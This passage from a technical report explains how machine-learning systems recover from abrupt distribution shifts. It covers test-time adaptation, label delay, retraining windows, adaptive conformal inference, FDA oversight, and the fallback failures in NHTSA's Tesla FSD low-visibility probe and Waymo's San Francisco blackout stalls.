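Zhou and colleagues checked the formula on a simulated problem with one adjustable number, whose best value jumped abruptly from 0 to 3. With an alignment of 0.2, recovery took an average of 323.5 steps at a batch size of 1, 82 at 4, 19 at 16 and 6 at 64. Multiplying steps by batch size gives between 304 and 384 inputs in every case, which a camera recording 30 frames a second would take 10 to 13 seconds to supply. A real network will have a different recovery time, and similar frames would lengthen it, but using larger batches would not avoid the wait.

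If the label-free signal is partly misaligned, some error can remain no matter how long the model adapts. The theory's guarantee for a whole stream also holds only if the tolerated error ε exceeds an amount proportional to the largest single jump. This is a modest condition when drift is small, but for an abrupt shift such as a tunnel exit, ε might have to be so large that the guarantee is of no practical use.

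### When adapting beats leaving the model alone

Adapting helps only if the new condition lasts long enough to make up for an initial loss of accuracy. Suppose adapting lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points for the first 10 seconds and raises it by 10 points afterwards. The gain then takes another 5 seconds to offset the loss, so the condition has to last more than 15 seconds. A car that passes through a tunnel in three seconds gets only the loss, and it comes out with a partly adapted network that has to recover again in daylight. A wildlife camera moved to a new valley has months to make up the loss.

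The model also has to be right often enough for its own predictions to be useful, and the stream has to contain enough variety. A parked car's camera may record the same wall for an hour. One frame from each of sixteen cars on different streets would make a far better batch, provided the same shift affects them all.

Adapting a model without labels suits covariate shift but not concept shift. In the reversed traffic lane, an update that minimizes entropy would only increase the model's confidence in its prediction that the lane is free.

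A car could avoid the recovery time for brief, recurring changes by storing separate normalisation statistics for daylight and tunnels, and using a map or a brightness threshold to switch between them at the tunnel entrance. The switch takes effect on the next frame, and an error in one frame cannot corrupt the statistics used for the next. This method would not help in a condition that nobody had recorded.

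An operator who lets a model adapt can keep the original weights, which takes few resources and makes a reset possible. Before deployment, the operator can replay labelled recordings, in their original order and at their original speed, to an adapting copy of the model and an unadapted one. The operator can then compare how the two perform in the first few seconds after each change and over the whole recording.

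## Retraining and recalibrating once labels arrive

A model needs labels to learn that a traffic lane has reversed, but they usually arrive after the shift has started to do harm.

### How label delay sets the pace

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), which tests fraud detection, defines label delay as the time between the arrival of an input and the arrival of its label. This delay can range from seconds to months. A forecast of electricity demand for the next 30 seconds gets its label after 30 seconds. A shop may learn that an order was fraudulent only weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge, and it has to store the order until then.

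*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) points out that if labels arrive d steps late, a model that trains on them is at least d steps behind the stream. Full recovery takes longer still:

recovery time = label delay + time to collect enough new examples + time to retrain and test.

Suppose fraud labels take 30 days to arrive, a new kind of fraud occurs 25 times a day, and the model needs 250 examples to learn it, which take 10 days to accumulate. If retraining and testing take two more days, recovery takes 30 + 10 + 2 = 42 days, and faster computers could shorten only the last two. At 2,000 orders an hour, about two million orders pass through the old model in that time.

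The newest data can also mislead because fraud reports arrive late. If the true fraud rate is 1% and half of all reports arrive within two weeks, orders from two weeks ago show a rate of 0.5%. A shop that treats every unreported order as legitimate would train its model to underestimate fraud. It can leave out recent orders, which makes the model even more out of date, or double the reported rate for two-week-old orders, which works only if victims report the new frauds as quickly as the old ones.

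### Paying for labels at the right moment

An operator can get labels sooner by paying someone to label selected inputs. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studies when to request these labels for an image classifier that otherwise adapts by lowering the entropy of its predictions, as Tent does. The images arrive in batches of 64, and the operator sets a labeling budget, such as one label for every two batches.

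For each batch, the software counts the predictions whose entropy is below a fixed limit. It requests a label if this count is high compared with the last 250 batches. With a budget of half a label per batch, "high" initially means in the top half. The software then adjusts that share to its spending:

share = r + (r × t − u) / 50,

where r is the budget per batch, t is the number of the current batch and u is the number of labels used so far. If it has used 60 labels by batch 100, the share falls to 0.5 + (50 − 60) / 50 = 0.3, so only batches in the top 30% qualify. If it falls more than one label behind its budget, it requests one whatever the count.

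Huzaifa and colleagues' method requests labels when the model is confident. They reason that a single label gives a very uncertain model a noisy update, while a partly adapted model can make better use of it. Within the chosen batch, the software selects the image for which the current network's prediction differs most from that of a network using a running average of its recent weights. If the current network gives "bus" a probability of 70% and the averaged one gives it 50%, the prediction is still changing and a label can influence it.

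The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where the types of image corruption follow one another in a continuous stream. ETA is a label-free method that ignores unreliable predictions. EATTA and HILTTA are earlier methods that require labels for every batch.

| Method | Labels per batch | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 70.9% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7% |
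| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% |

Timing accounts for a small part of this. With half a label per batch and the same rule for choosing images, spreading the label requests evenly gave an error of 54.9%, which is 0.7 percentage points higher than with better timing. Having any labels mattered more. On ImageNet-K, another set of images unlike the training photographs, one label for every five batches (320 images) cut a transformer network's error from 66.8% to 59.1%.

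The timing rule may work worst just after an abrupt change. A network that suddenly becomes less confident produces a low count compared with the previous 250 batches, so the software would delay requesting labels until it fell behind its budget. Huzaifa and colleagues found that the software requested more labels early in the stream, but in those tests the shift was present from the first batch, so the software had no easier period to compare with.

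Those results also assume that labels arrive instantly. When the researchers delayed them, the transformer's error on ImageNet-K, with half a label per batch, rose from 58.0% to 67.9% at a delay of 50 batches and to 93.0% at 200. Its error without any labels was 66.8%, so labels that came 50 batches late were worse than none. At 30 images a second, 50 batches take 107 seconds, which gives a remote worker little time to label an image. ResNet-50's error on the same images rose only from 64.6% to 66.2% at the longest delay.

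Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that late labels can be harmful because the network has changed a lot since it requested them. They propose giving late labels less weight. The labels are still correct, so the operator can save them for ordinary retraining.

### How far back to train

Five days after a shift, a 30-day training window holds 17% post-shift data and a 10-day window holds 50%, but the shorter window has only a third of the examples. If labels take five days to arrive, neither window holds any labeled post-shift data yet.

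Which window is better depends on the size of the shift. Suppose a shop forecasts daily sales as the average over the window, and sales normally vary by 30 units from day to day. The forecast has an error from outdated days and an error from chance:

typical error = √((jump × share of old days)² + (30 / √days)²).

The table gives the typical error in units, five days after a jump in average sales.

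| Jump in daily sales | 30-day window | 10-day window | 5-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| 100 | 84 | 51 | 13 |

The shop should keep the long window after a small shift and discard all the data from before a large one. To use the five-day window, it has to know when the shift began, which a method such as ADWIN can estimate. A model with thousands of parameters needs far more data than an average does, so for such a model the long window would remain the better choice at larger shifts than it does in this table.

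Weighting recent days more heavily is a less drastic alternative. If each day counts 90% as much as the day after it, the newest five days have 41% of the total weight, and random error is as low as with 19 equally weighted days. An equally weighted window that gave those five days about the same share would cover only 12 days. However, fifteen days after the shift, old data still have 21% of the weight under this scheme, whereas the 12-day window no longer contains any.

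After a pure covariate shift, the operator can reuse old labels without waiting for new ones. If the share of young customers rises from 20% to 60%, the shop can weight each young customer in its old records by 3 and everyone else by 0.5, then retrain the same day. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, discuss an earlier method that reweights data this way to set prediction ranges. They note that it requires an accurate estimate of how the inputs changed and an unchanged relation between inputs and labels.

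### Stored models, shadow tests and rollback

When a condition such as weekend travel or Cyber Monday returns, a stored model may already fit it. Choosing between stored models takes far fewer labels than training a new one. If a stored model correctly predicts 45 of the first 50 new labels and the current model predicts 35, the gap is unlikely to be chance. With dozens of stored models, though, one could easily do well on 50 labels by luck.

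A newly trained model needs a test on live data before it replaces the old one. In a shadow test, both models process the same inputs, but only the old model's outputs are used. The operator can see immediately how often the two disagree, but has to wait for labels to find out which is right. By standard sample-size formulas, distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 6% takes roughly 8,000 labelled orders per model. A shop with 2,000 orders an hour collects that many in four hours, but their labels take weeks to arrive.

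An operator who can't wait that long could let the new model decide a small share of cases, say 5%, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. This also reveals effects that a shadow test misses, such as customers reacting to the new model's decisions.

Rollback undoes a bad update by returning to the previous version. For this to work, the operator has to save the old weights together with the code that prepares the inputs and the thresholds that turn outputs into decisions. Running old weights with new input code could repeat the Fahrenheit and Celsius error. Rollback can't undo a change in the data, which is why ECMWF could not keep its earlier ensemble model.

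### Faulty and short-lived training data

Retraining can turn a temporary fault into a longer-lasting one. Suppose a shop sells ten more ice creams for every degree above the average temperature. A sensor fault then replaces 40% of the temperature readings with unrelated values of the same spread. A model that retrains on these data learns a weaker effect:

(1 − 0.4) × 10 = 6 ice creams per degree.

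While the fault lasts, this is the best simple rule for the readings the model gets. But once an engineer repairs the sensor, a day five degrees warmer than average brings 50 extra sales, and the model predicts only 30, whereas the old model would have correctly predicted 50.

Accurate data can mislead in the same way if they describe a brief event. Suppose a shop that normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a day sells 300 on each of two days of panic buying. A forecast from a 10-day average then rises to 140, and one from a 30-day average rises to 113. The shorter window drops the panic days sooner, but the shop orders almost 400 packs too many either way, because each panic day adds 200 / 10 = 20 packs to each of the next ten forecasts or 200 / 30 = 6.7 packs to each of the next thirty. The shop can avoid this by leaving the two days out of the average and saving them for use in the next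 panic, but on the second day it may not know whether the change will last.

A model's own decisions can also distort its training data. If a fraud model refuses every order whose billing and delivery addresses differ, the shop never learns which of those orders were honest, much as Instacart got few new records for the items it hid. The shop then has no recent labels for such orders when it trains the next model. Staff can check a small random sample of the refused orders to get some.

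When a drift alarm goes off, the operator can hold back the affected data from automatic retraining until someone has found the cause. If the cause was a change of units, an engineer can convert the stored values and retrain on them. Values that a bug has overwritten with −1 are lost unless the operator kept the raw inputs.

### Adjusting the range and leaving the model alone

Some models give a range with each forecast, such as "38 to 62 deliveries". Coverage is the share of forecasts whose range contains the true value. After a shift, an operator can restore coverage by widening the ranges, without retraining the model.

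Conformal prediction sets a forecast's range from the model's past errors, which make up the calibration set. If 90% of those errors were 12 deliveries or fewer, a forecast of 50 deliveries gets a range from 38 to 62. As long as past and future cases are exchangeable, about 90% of the ranges contain the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve and their spread doubles overnight, ranges of the same width contain the true value only 59% of the time.

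Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, changes the percentage. The range covers a share 1 − α_t of the calibration errors, and each new label updates α_t:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of each step. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and widens the next range. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

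If α_t starts at 0.1, ten misses in a row lower it to 0.055, and the range then covers 94.5% of the calibration errors. After 23 misses in a row, α_t is −0.0035. A negative α_t would require the range to cover more than 100% of the calibration errors, so the range becomes unlimited. An unlimited range can't miss, so α_t rises and is above zero eight steps later.

This can go wrong if the calibration set never changes and every new error is larger than any error in it. Once α_t recovers, the first limited range misses, α_t drops below zero again, and roughly nine unlimited ranges follow. Coverage then settles at about the 90% target, but none of the ranges is useful. Adding recent errors to the calibration set prevents this, and Gibbs and Candès recommend updating the set regularly.

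They prove a limit on how far the average miss rate over T steps can be from the target:

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof relies on α_t staying between −γ and 1 + γ. A negative α_t makes a miss impossible, so the next update raises it. An α_t above 1 makes the range empty, which guarantees a miss, so the next update lowers it. Since α_t equals its starting value plus γ times the sum of the differences α − err_t so far, that sum must stay bounded too.

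With the values above, the limit is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000 for any stream, however abruptly the data change. But it is 1.81 after 100 steps, and a miss rate can't differ from 0.1 by more than 0.9, so the limit is uninformative for about the first 200 steps. The 23 consecutive misses would change a 10,000-step average by only 0.2 percentage points, but in an hourly forecast of hospital admissions they would amount to almost a whole day of wrong ranges. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction because it holds only on average over the stream.

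Gibbs and Candès argue that the limit is close to the true worst case just after the start, when α_t may be far from its best value. A sudden shift has the same effect, because it moves the best value. In a simplified version of their method without random noise, suppose α_t is 0.1 when a shift moves its best value to 0.02. The miss rate jumps to 17%, and the excess over 10% takes about 150 steps to halve. Raising γ to 0.05 cuts that time to 15 steps, but a single chance miss then lowers α_t by 0.045, almost half its normal value.

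In tests on daily share-price volatility, ranges with a fixed α lost coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges kept coverage close to 90%. But each coverage figure was an average over 500 trading days, so the results do not show how the ranges performed in the first days of the crisis.

### Abrupt changes and late labels

The update needs a label, so label delay slows it too. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of τ steps splits the method into τ interleaved sequences. With a delay of five, the first, sixth and eleventh forecasts belong to one sequence, and the second, seventh and twelfth belong to another. Each sequence is updated only from its own misses, and the upper limit on the average miss rate becomes τ times as large. With a delay of ten steps, that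 limit takes 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 to fall to 0.18.

They also simulated abrupt changes in a model's errors, using a calibration set of the latest 250 or 100 errors. The target coverage was 90%, and they counted the steps until average coverage over recent forecasts was back above 89%.

| Change in the errors | Label delay | Recovery with 250 errors | Recovery with 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
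| Average moves by 4 | 5 steps | 131 steps | 117 steps |
| Average moves by 4 | 40 steps | 114 steps | 111 steps |
| Variance ratio of 8 | 5 steps | 165 steps | 166 steps |
| Variance ratio of 8 | 40 steps | 143 steps | 175 steps |

Longer delays generally made the drop in coverage deeper but did not always make it last longer. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that the duration did not always increase because they chose the best γ separately for each delay. They could do this only because they had the whole simulated stream, whereas an operator has to choose γ before the shift. Part of the recovery time may come from averaging over the last 100 forecasts, as in their plots, because each miss then affects the average for 100 steps.

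Recovery was faster with the shorter calibration set in 24 of 28 tests where the average error changed, but faster with the longer set in 27 of 35 tests where the spread changed. The second comparison is less clear because the selection rule had also picked a smaller γ for the shorter set.

Several later variants aim to recover faster. Gibbs and Candès's DtACI, from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts to the size of the shift and has bounded error over short periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past predictions as new data arrive, so that the calibration errors better match current conditions. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds up the coverage error over time and treats a large total as a sign that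 the distribution has changed.

*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) keeps a separate α_t for each recurring state of the stream, such as rush hour and night. Suppose the best value for rush hour is 0.02, the stored rush-hour value is 0.03, and a single shared value would be 0.10 when rush hour begins. The stored value is then off by 0.01 instead of 0.08, which makes the theoretical limit on the coverage error an eighth as large. This works only if the software correctly predicts when the state changes.

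Methods usually restore coverage by widening their prediction ranges. In simulations with an abrupt change, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that methods with fixed settings recovered slowly and covered too few cases. Adaptive conformal inference and DtACI restored coverage mainly by widening the ranges for all inputs. The paper's method widens them most where errors are largest, and reached target coverage with much narrower ranges. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) compared gradual and rapid shifts in the first stage of a two-stage model. With a target of 90%, a standard method covered 73% of cases under the gradual shift and 69% under the rapid one. The paper's method covered 84% and 80%, but its ranges were wider and it sometimes gave no range.

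Frequent adjustment can also make ranges worse when nothing has changed. On stable simulated data, El Halabi and Brandt found that a large γ made a combined score for width and misses about 7% worse. Gui, Barber and Ma explain in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) why some of this loss is unavoidable. Perfect 90% ranges would produce about 1,000 misses in 10,000 steps, give or take 30. Over a million steps, the random variation grows to 300 misses, but adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 always keeps the total within 181 of its target. It therefore has to offset chance variation by widening ranges that were already right.

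Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid this drawback if it lets the total vary at least as much as it would by chance. One known way to relax the control is to shrink the adjustments over time, for instance in proportion to 1/√t. After 10,000 time steps without a shift, each adjustment would be a hundredth of its original size, so the method would respond very slowly to a sudden change.

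### What the FDA expects of medical devices

A manufacturer of medical software may need regulatory review before releasing a retrained model if the change is significant. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this review. Its final guidance of August 2025 covers the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes future updates to a model when it first applies for authorisation. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer has to specify and validate the changes in advance and then carry them out exactly as planned. It can then release those updates without a new submission each time.

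Such a plan could speed up recovery from a shift that the manufacturer foresaw, such as a hospital replacing its scanners. It is less likely to help with a new disease. A plan to retrain on recent local data might cover one in principle, but its tests would still need labels from the new patients.

The FDA's expectations for monitoring are less settled, because its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, contains non-binding recommendations. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that the draft warns that performance may change or degrade after deployment and says manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to such changes. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* says these plans would include ways to monitor shifts in the input data and deploy corrections.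 The manufacturer would document minor changes internally if its approved plan covered them, and other changes would need a focused review or a new submission.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how these devices perform in use. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the topics included data sources, monitoring tools and the triggers for reassessing a device. The director of the FDA's device centre told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the agency was still working through comments on the January 2025 draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

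In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). It lists shadow deployment as one way to confirm that a device works (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Manufacturers may also need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). An outside company often supplies that model, and an update to it could suddenly change a device's behaviour. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and it has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice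 (RAPS, *GenAI*).

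## Warnings, fallbacks and handing over to people

Retraining takes days or weeks, and even a network that adapts while it runs may need longer than a car spends in a tunnel. Until the model can be trusted again, the system needs a simpler or safer behaviour to fall back on.

### What each fallback requires

| Fallback | What it requires | How an abrupt shift can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Use another sensor | A sensor that still works, and software that knows which one to trust | The same condition degrades both sensors |
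| Slow down | A current estimate of how far the system can see | The software overestimates that distance |
| Stop | Time to brake, and a place where a stationary car is safe | The car stops in a live traffic lane |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Inputs that do not come from the failed model | Both controllers use the same faulty data |
| Call a person | Someone who is free, informed and able to act in time | Many systems call at once |

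Slowing down works if the car can stop within the distance it can see:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d,

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, a its braking rate and d the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at 30 metres per second needs 105 metres. If fog cuts the detection distance to 50 metres, the highest safe speed is 19 metres per second. A car that enters the fog at 30 covers about 75 metres before it has slowed to 19, and for that stretch it cannot avoid a stopped vehicle that it detects at 50 metres.

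Stopping takes longer still, since gentle braking from 30 metres per second, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. The car should stop where other drivers expect a stationary vehicle. SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, calls the safe end state a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum level of safety for that condition. He says a car arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to take over on request, if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not pause. To count as level 4, it would have to keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

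In a car, a simpler controller might hold the lane and brake, using wheel speed and the last reliable view of the road. Other systems can have similar fallbacks. ECMWF still runs its physics-based forecasts alongside its machine-learning ones. A shop can send every large order to a human reviewer. A hospital can go back to fixed limits on temperature and heart rate, provided nurses still know how to use them.

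Engineers decide in advance where a system may run without a fallback. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions they designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. A regulator can limit approval to that domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, approved a larger domain for the robotaxi company Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). A car can check a geographic boundary against a map, but a limit on fog is much harder to check because fog degrades the sensors the car uses to measure it.

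### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when it fails. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver.

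The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), FSD was engaged in all four crashes, and in one the car killed a pedestrian. By the time the agency finished the first phase of the investigation in March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one and one that caused an injury.

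NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the results of that phase. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD either did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

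These findings are about particular crashes, and the claim that FSD has a safety defect is still an allegation. NHTSA says only that the data "raise concerns". On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper investigation that can lead to a recall. The new phase covers six more incidents that may be related and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. The vehicle count is of cars that have the system, whether or not it has failed in them.

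Nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often the warnings fail, because NHTSA has not published how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. If that analysis is right, the update would have prevented at most three crashes, because an earlier alert might only have reduced the speed of impact. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

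### From the first glare to the driver's foot

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. One of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), divides the delay before a handover into intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the software recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from recognition to the alert
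- from the alert to disengagement.

NHTSA measures the time to the decision and the time to the alert, both starting from recognition, so the two intervals can overlap. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers by itself at or before disengagement, and which conditions the software cannot recognise.

This example shows why the agency needs the separate intervals. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when glare keeps its cameras from detecting a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The alert comes half a second after recognition. The driver looks up, sees the vehicle and, 1.5 seconds after the alert, brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In two of the cases below, the car also starts slowing by itself at 3 metres per second squared as soon as recognition occurs.

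| Time to recognise the glare | Car slows by itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | No | Hits at 23 metres per second |
| 2 seconds | Yes | Hits at 12 metres per second |
| 1 second | No | Hits at 13 metres per second |
| 1 second | Yes | Stops 18 metres short |

Slowing before the driver responds helps about as much here as recognising the glare a second sooner. But a car that brakes for harmless haze may be hit from behind, so the usual trade-off between delay and false alarms applies. NHTSA asks Tesla what it changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases.

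The letter also asks for the size of the data sets behind two versions of the detection software, and for the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. The software meant to detect unfamiliar conditions is therefore a trained model too, and it can fail on conditions that were rare in its training data.

An alert works only if the driver notices it. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and Tesla's reasons are not public. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less when it is a false alarm, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it.

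Tesla monitors drivers' attention with a cabin camera. Digital Trends (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can blind the outside cameras and also lead drivers to put on sunglasses, so it can weaken both the model and the check on its human fallback. According to Tesla's release notes for FSD version 15, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), monitoring will work more often with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the driver profiles meant for higher speeds, where the car travels farther during each second of inattention.

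Advertising can also weaken the fallback, because a driver who believes the system works in all conditions has little reason to watch the road more closely in fog. NHTSA lists 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether each implies more capability than the system has.

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a car that loses its view has no driver to warn and has to slow down, stop or get help from outside.

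### Photon counting and Tesla's replies

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results, the hardware and software versions that have it, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

The claim is hard to judge without that description. If photon-counting means that the network receives the sensor's raw values instead of a processed image, it could preserve some detail. Raw values with 12 bits cover about 12 stops of brightness, compared with eight for an 8-bit image. But raw values also clip once a pixel is full, and they cannot remove light scattered inside the lens or reveal a car behind thick dust. Glare was only one of the conditions in the nine crashes.

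Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon-counting, past changes to the software and false braking. The answer on the intervals before a handover was still due in August. (In the first phase, NHTSA (2024) had allowed Tesla six extra weeks for one answer.) As of December 2026, there was no public sign of the answers, a recall or a decision to close the case.

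### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Musk defended removing radar. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain.

A second sensor can indeed make an estimate worse. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre and a radar with an error of 4 metres. If the errors are independent and the software gives the camera a weight w, the combined error is

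√((w × 1)² + ((1 − w) × 4)²).

On a clear day, weighting the camera and this radar equally gives an error of 2.1 metres, twice the camera's own error. Even the best weighting, 94% for the camera, gives an error of 0.97 metres, hardly better than the camera alone.

If glare raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the best weight for the camera falls to 14% and the combined error is 3.7 metres. Software that keeps the clear-day weight of 94% gets an error of 9.4 metres, so the radar is nearly useless unless the software detects that the camera has degraded. A system with a second sensor therefore still needs to detect degradation, although a sudden disagreement between the two sensors makes this easier.

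Musk's argument also depends on the quality of the radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* quotes private messages in which he conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which openly criticizes Tesla's decision, replies that such radars are now common.

The article takes its title from "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave to NHTSA in the first phase. The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek infers that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but its contents are not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla measured.

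Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust far better than the light that cameras and lidar use, and sun glare does not affect them. However, ordinary car radar has low resolution and receives echoes from bridges and signs, so software often discounts stationary objects. That may be one reason radar did not prevent the earlier Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Heavy rain also weakens radar's signal, and wet snow on the bumper can block it.

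Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark, but fog, dust and snow scatter the pulses much as they scatter visible light. Jalopnik's statement that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar is therefore too broad, at least for lidar.

Shared weaknesses matter because they remove most of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of vehicles. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same vehicle in 1 case in 10,000. But suppose all the misses happen in heavy snow, which makes up 2% of the driving, and each sensor misses half the vehicles there. Then both miss

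0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%,

or 50 in 10,000, even if chance alone decides which vehicles each sensor misses in the snow.

The physical case for adding a good radar to the cameras is strong for glare and airborne dust, especially for tracking a moving vehicle ahead. We don't know how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. NHTSA has asked Tesla how far each of its sensors can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would be more useful than either side's general claims.

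More sensors do not help when a car detects the scene correctly but is uncertain how to respond. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, but thousands of working sensors did not prevent the company's problems in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

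Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger one, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation that the requests piled up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

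In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. This fits Waymo's explanation, because cars that could not cope with a junction whose traffic lights were out would have needed retrieval far more often.

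The count is of stops, and a single car can stop several times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) instead reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That is unlikely, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars.

Waymo's early account left out much of the harm. In January 2026 its representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, officials described at least three such instances. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers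 called Waymo's hotline 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

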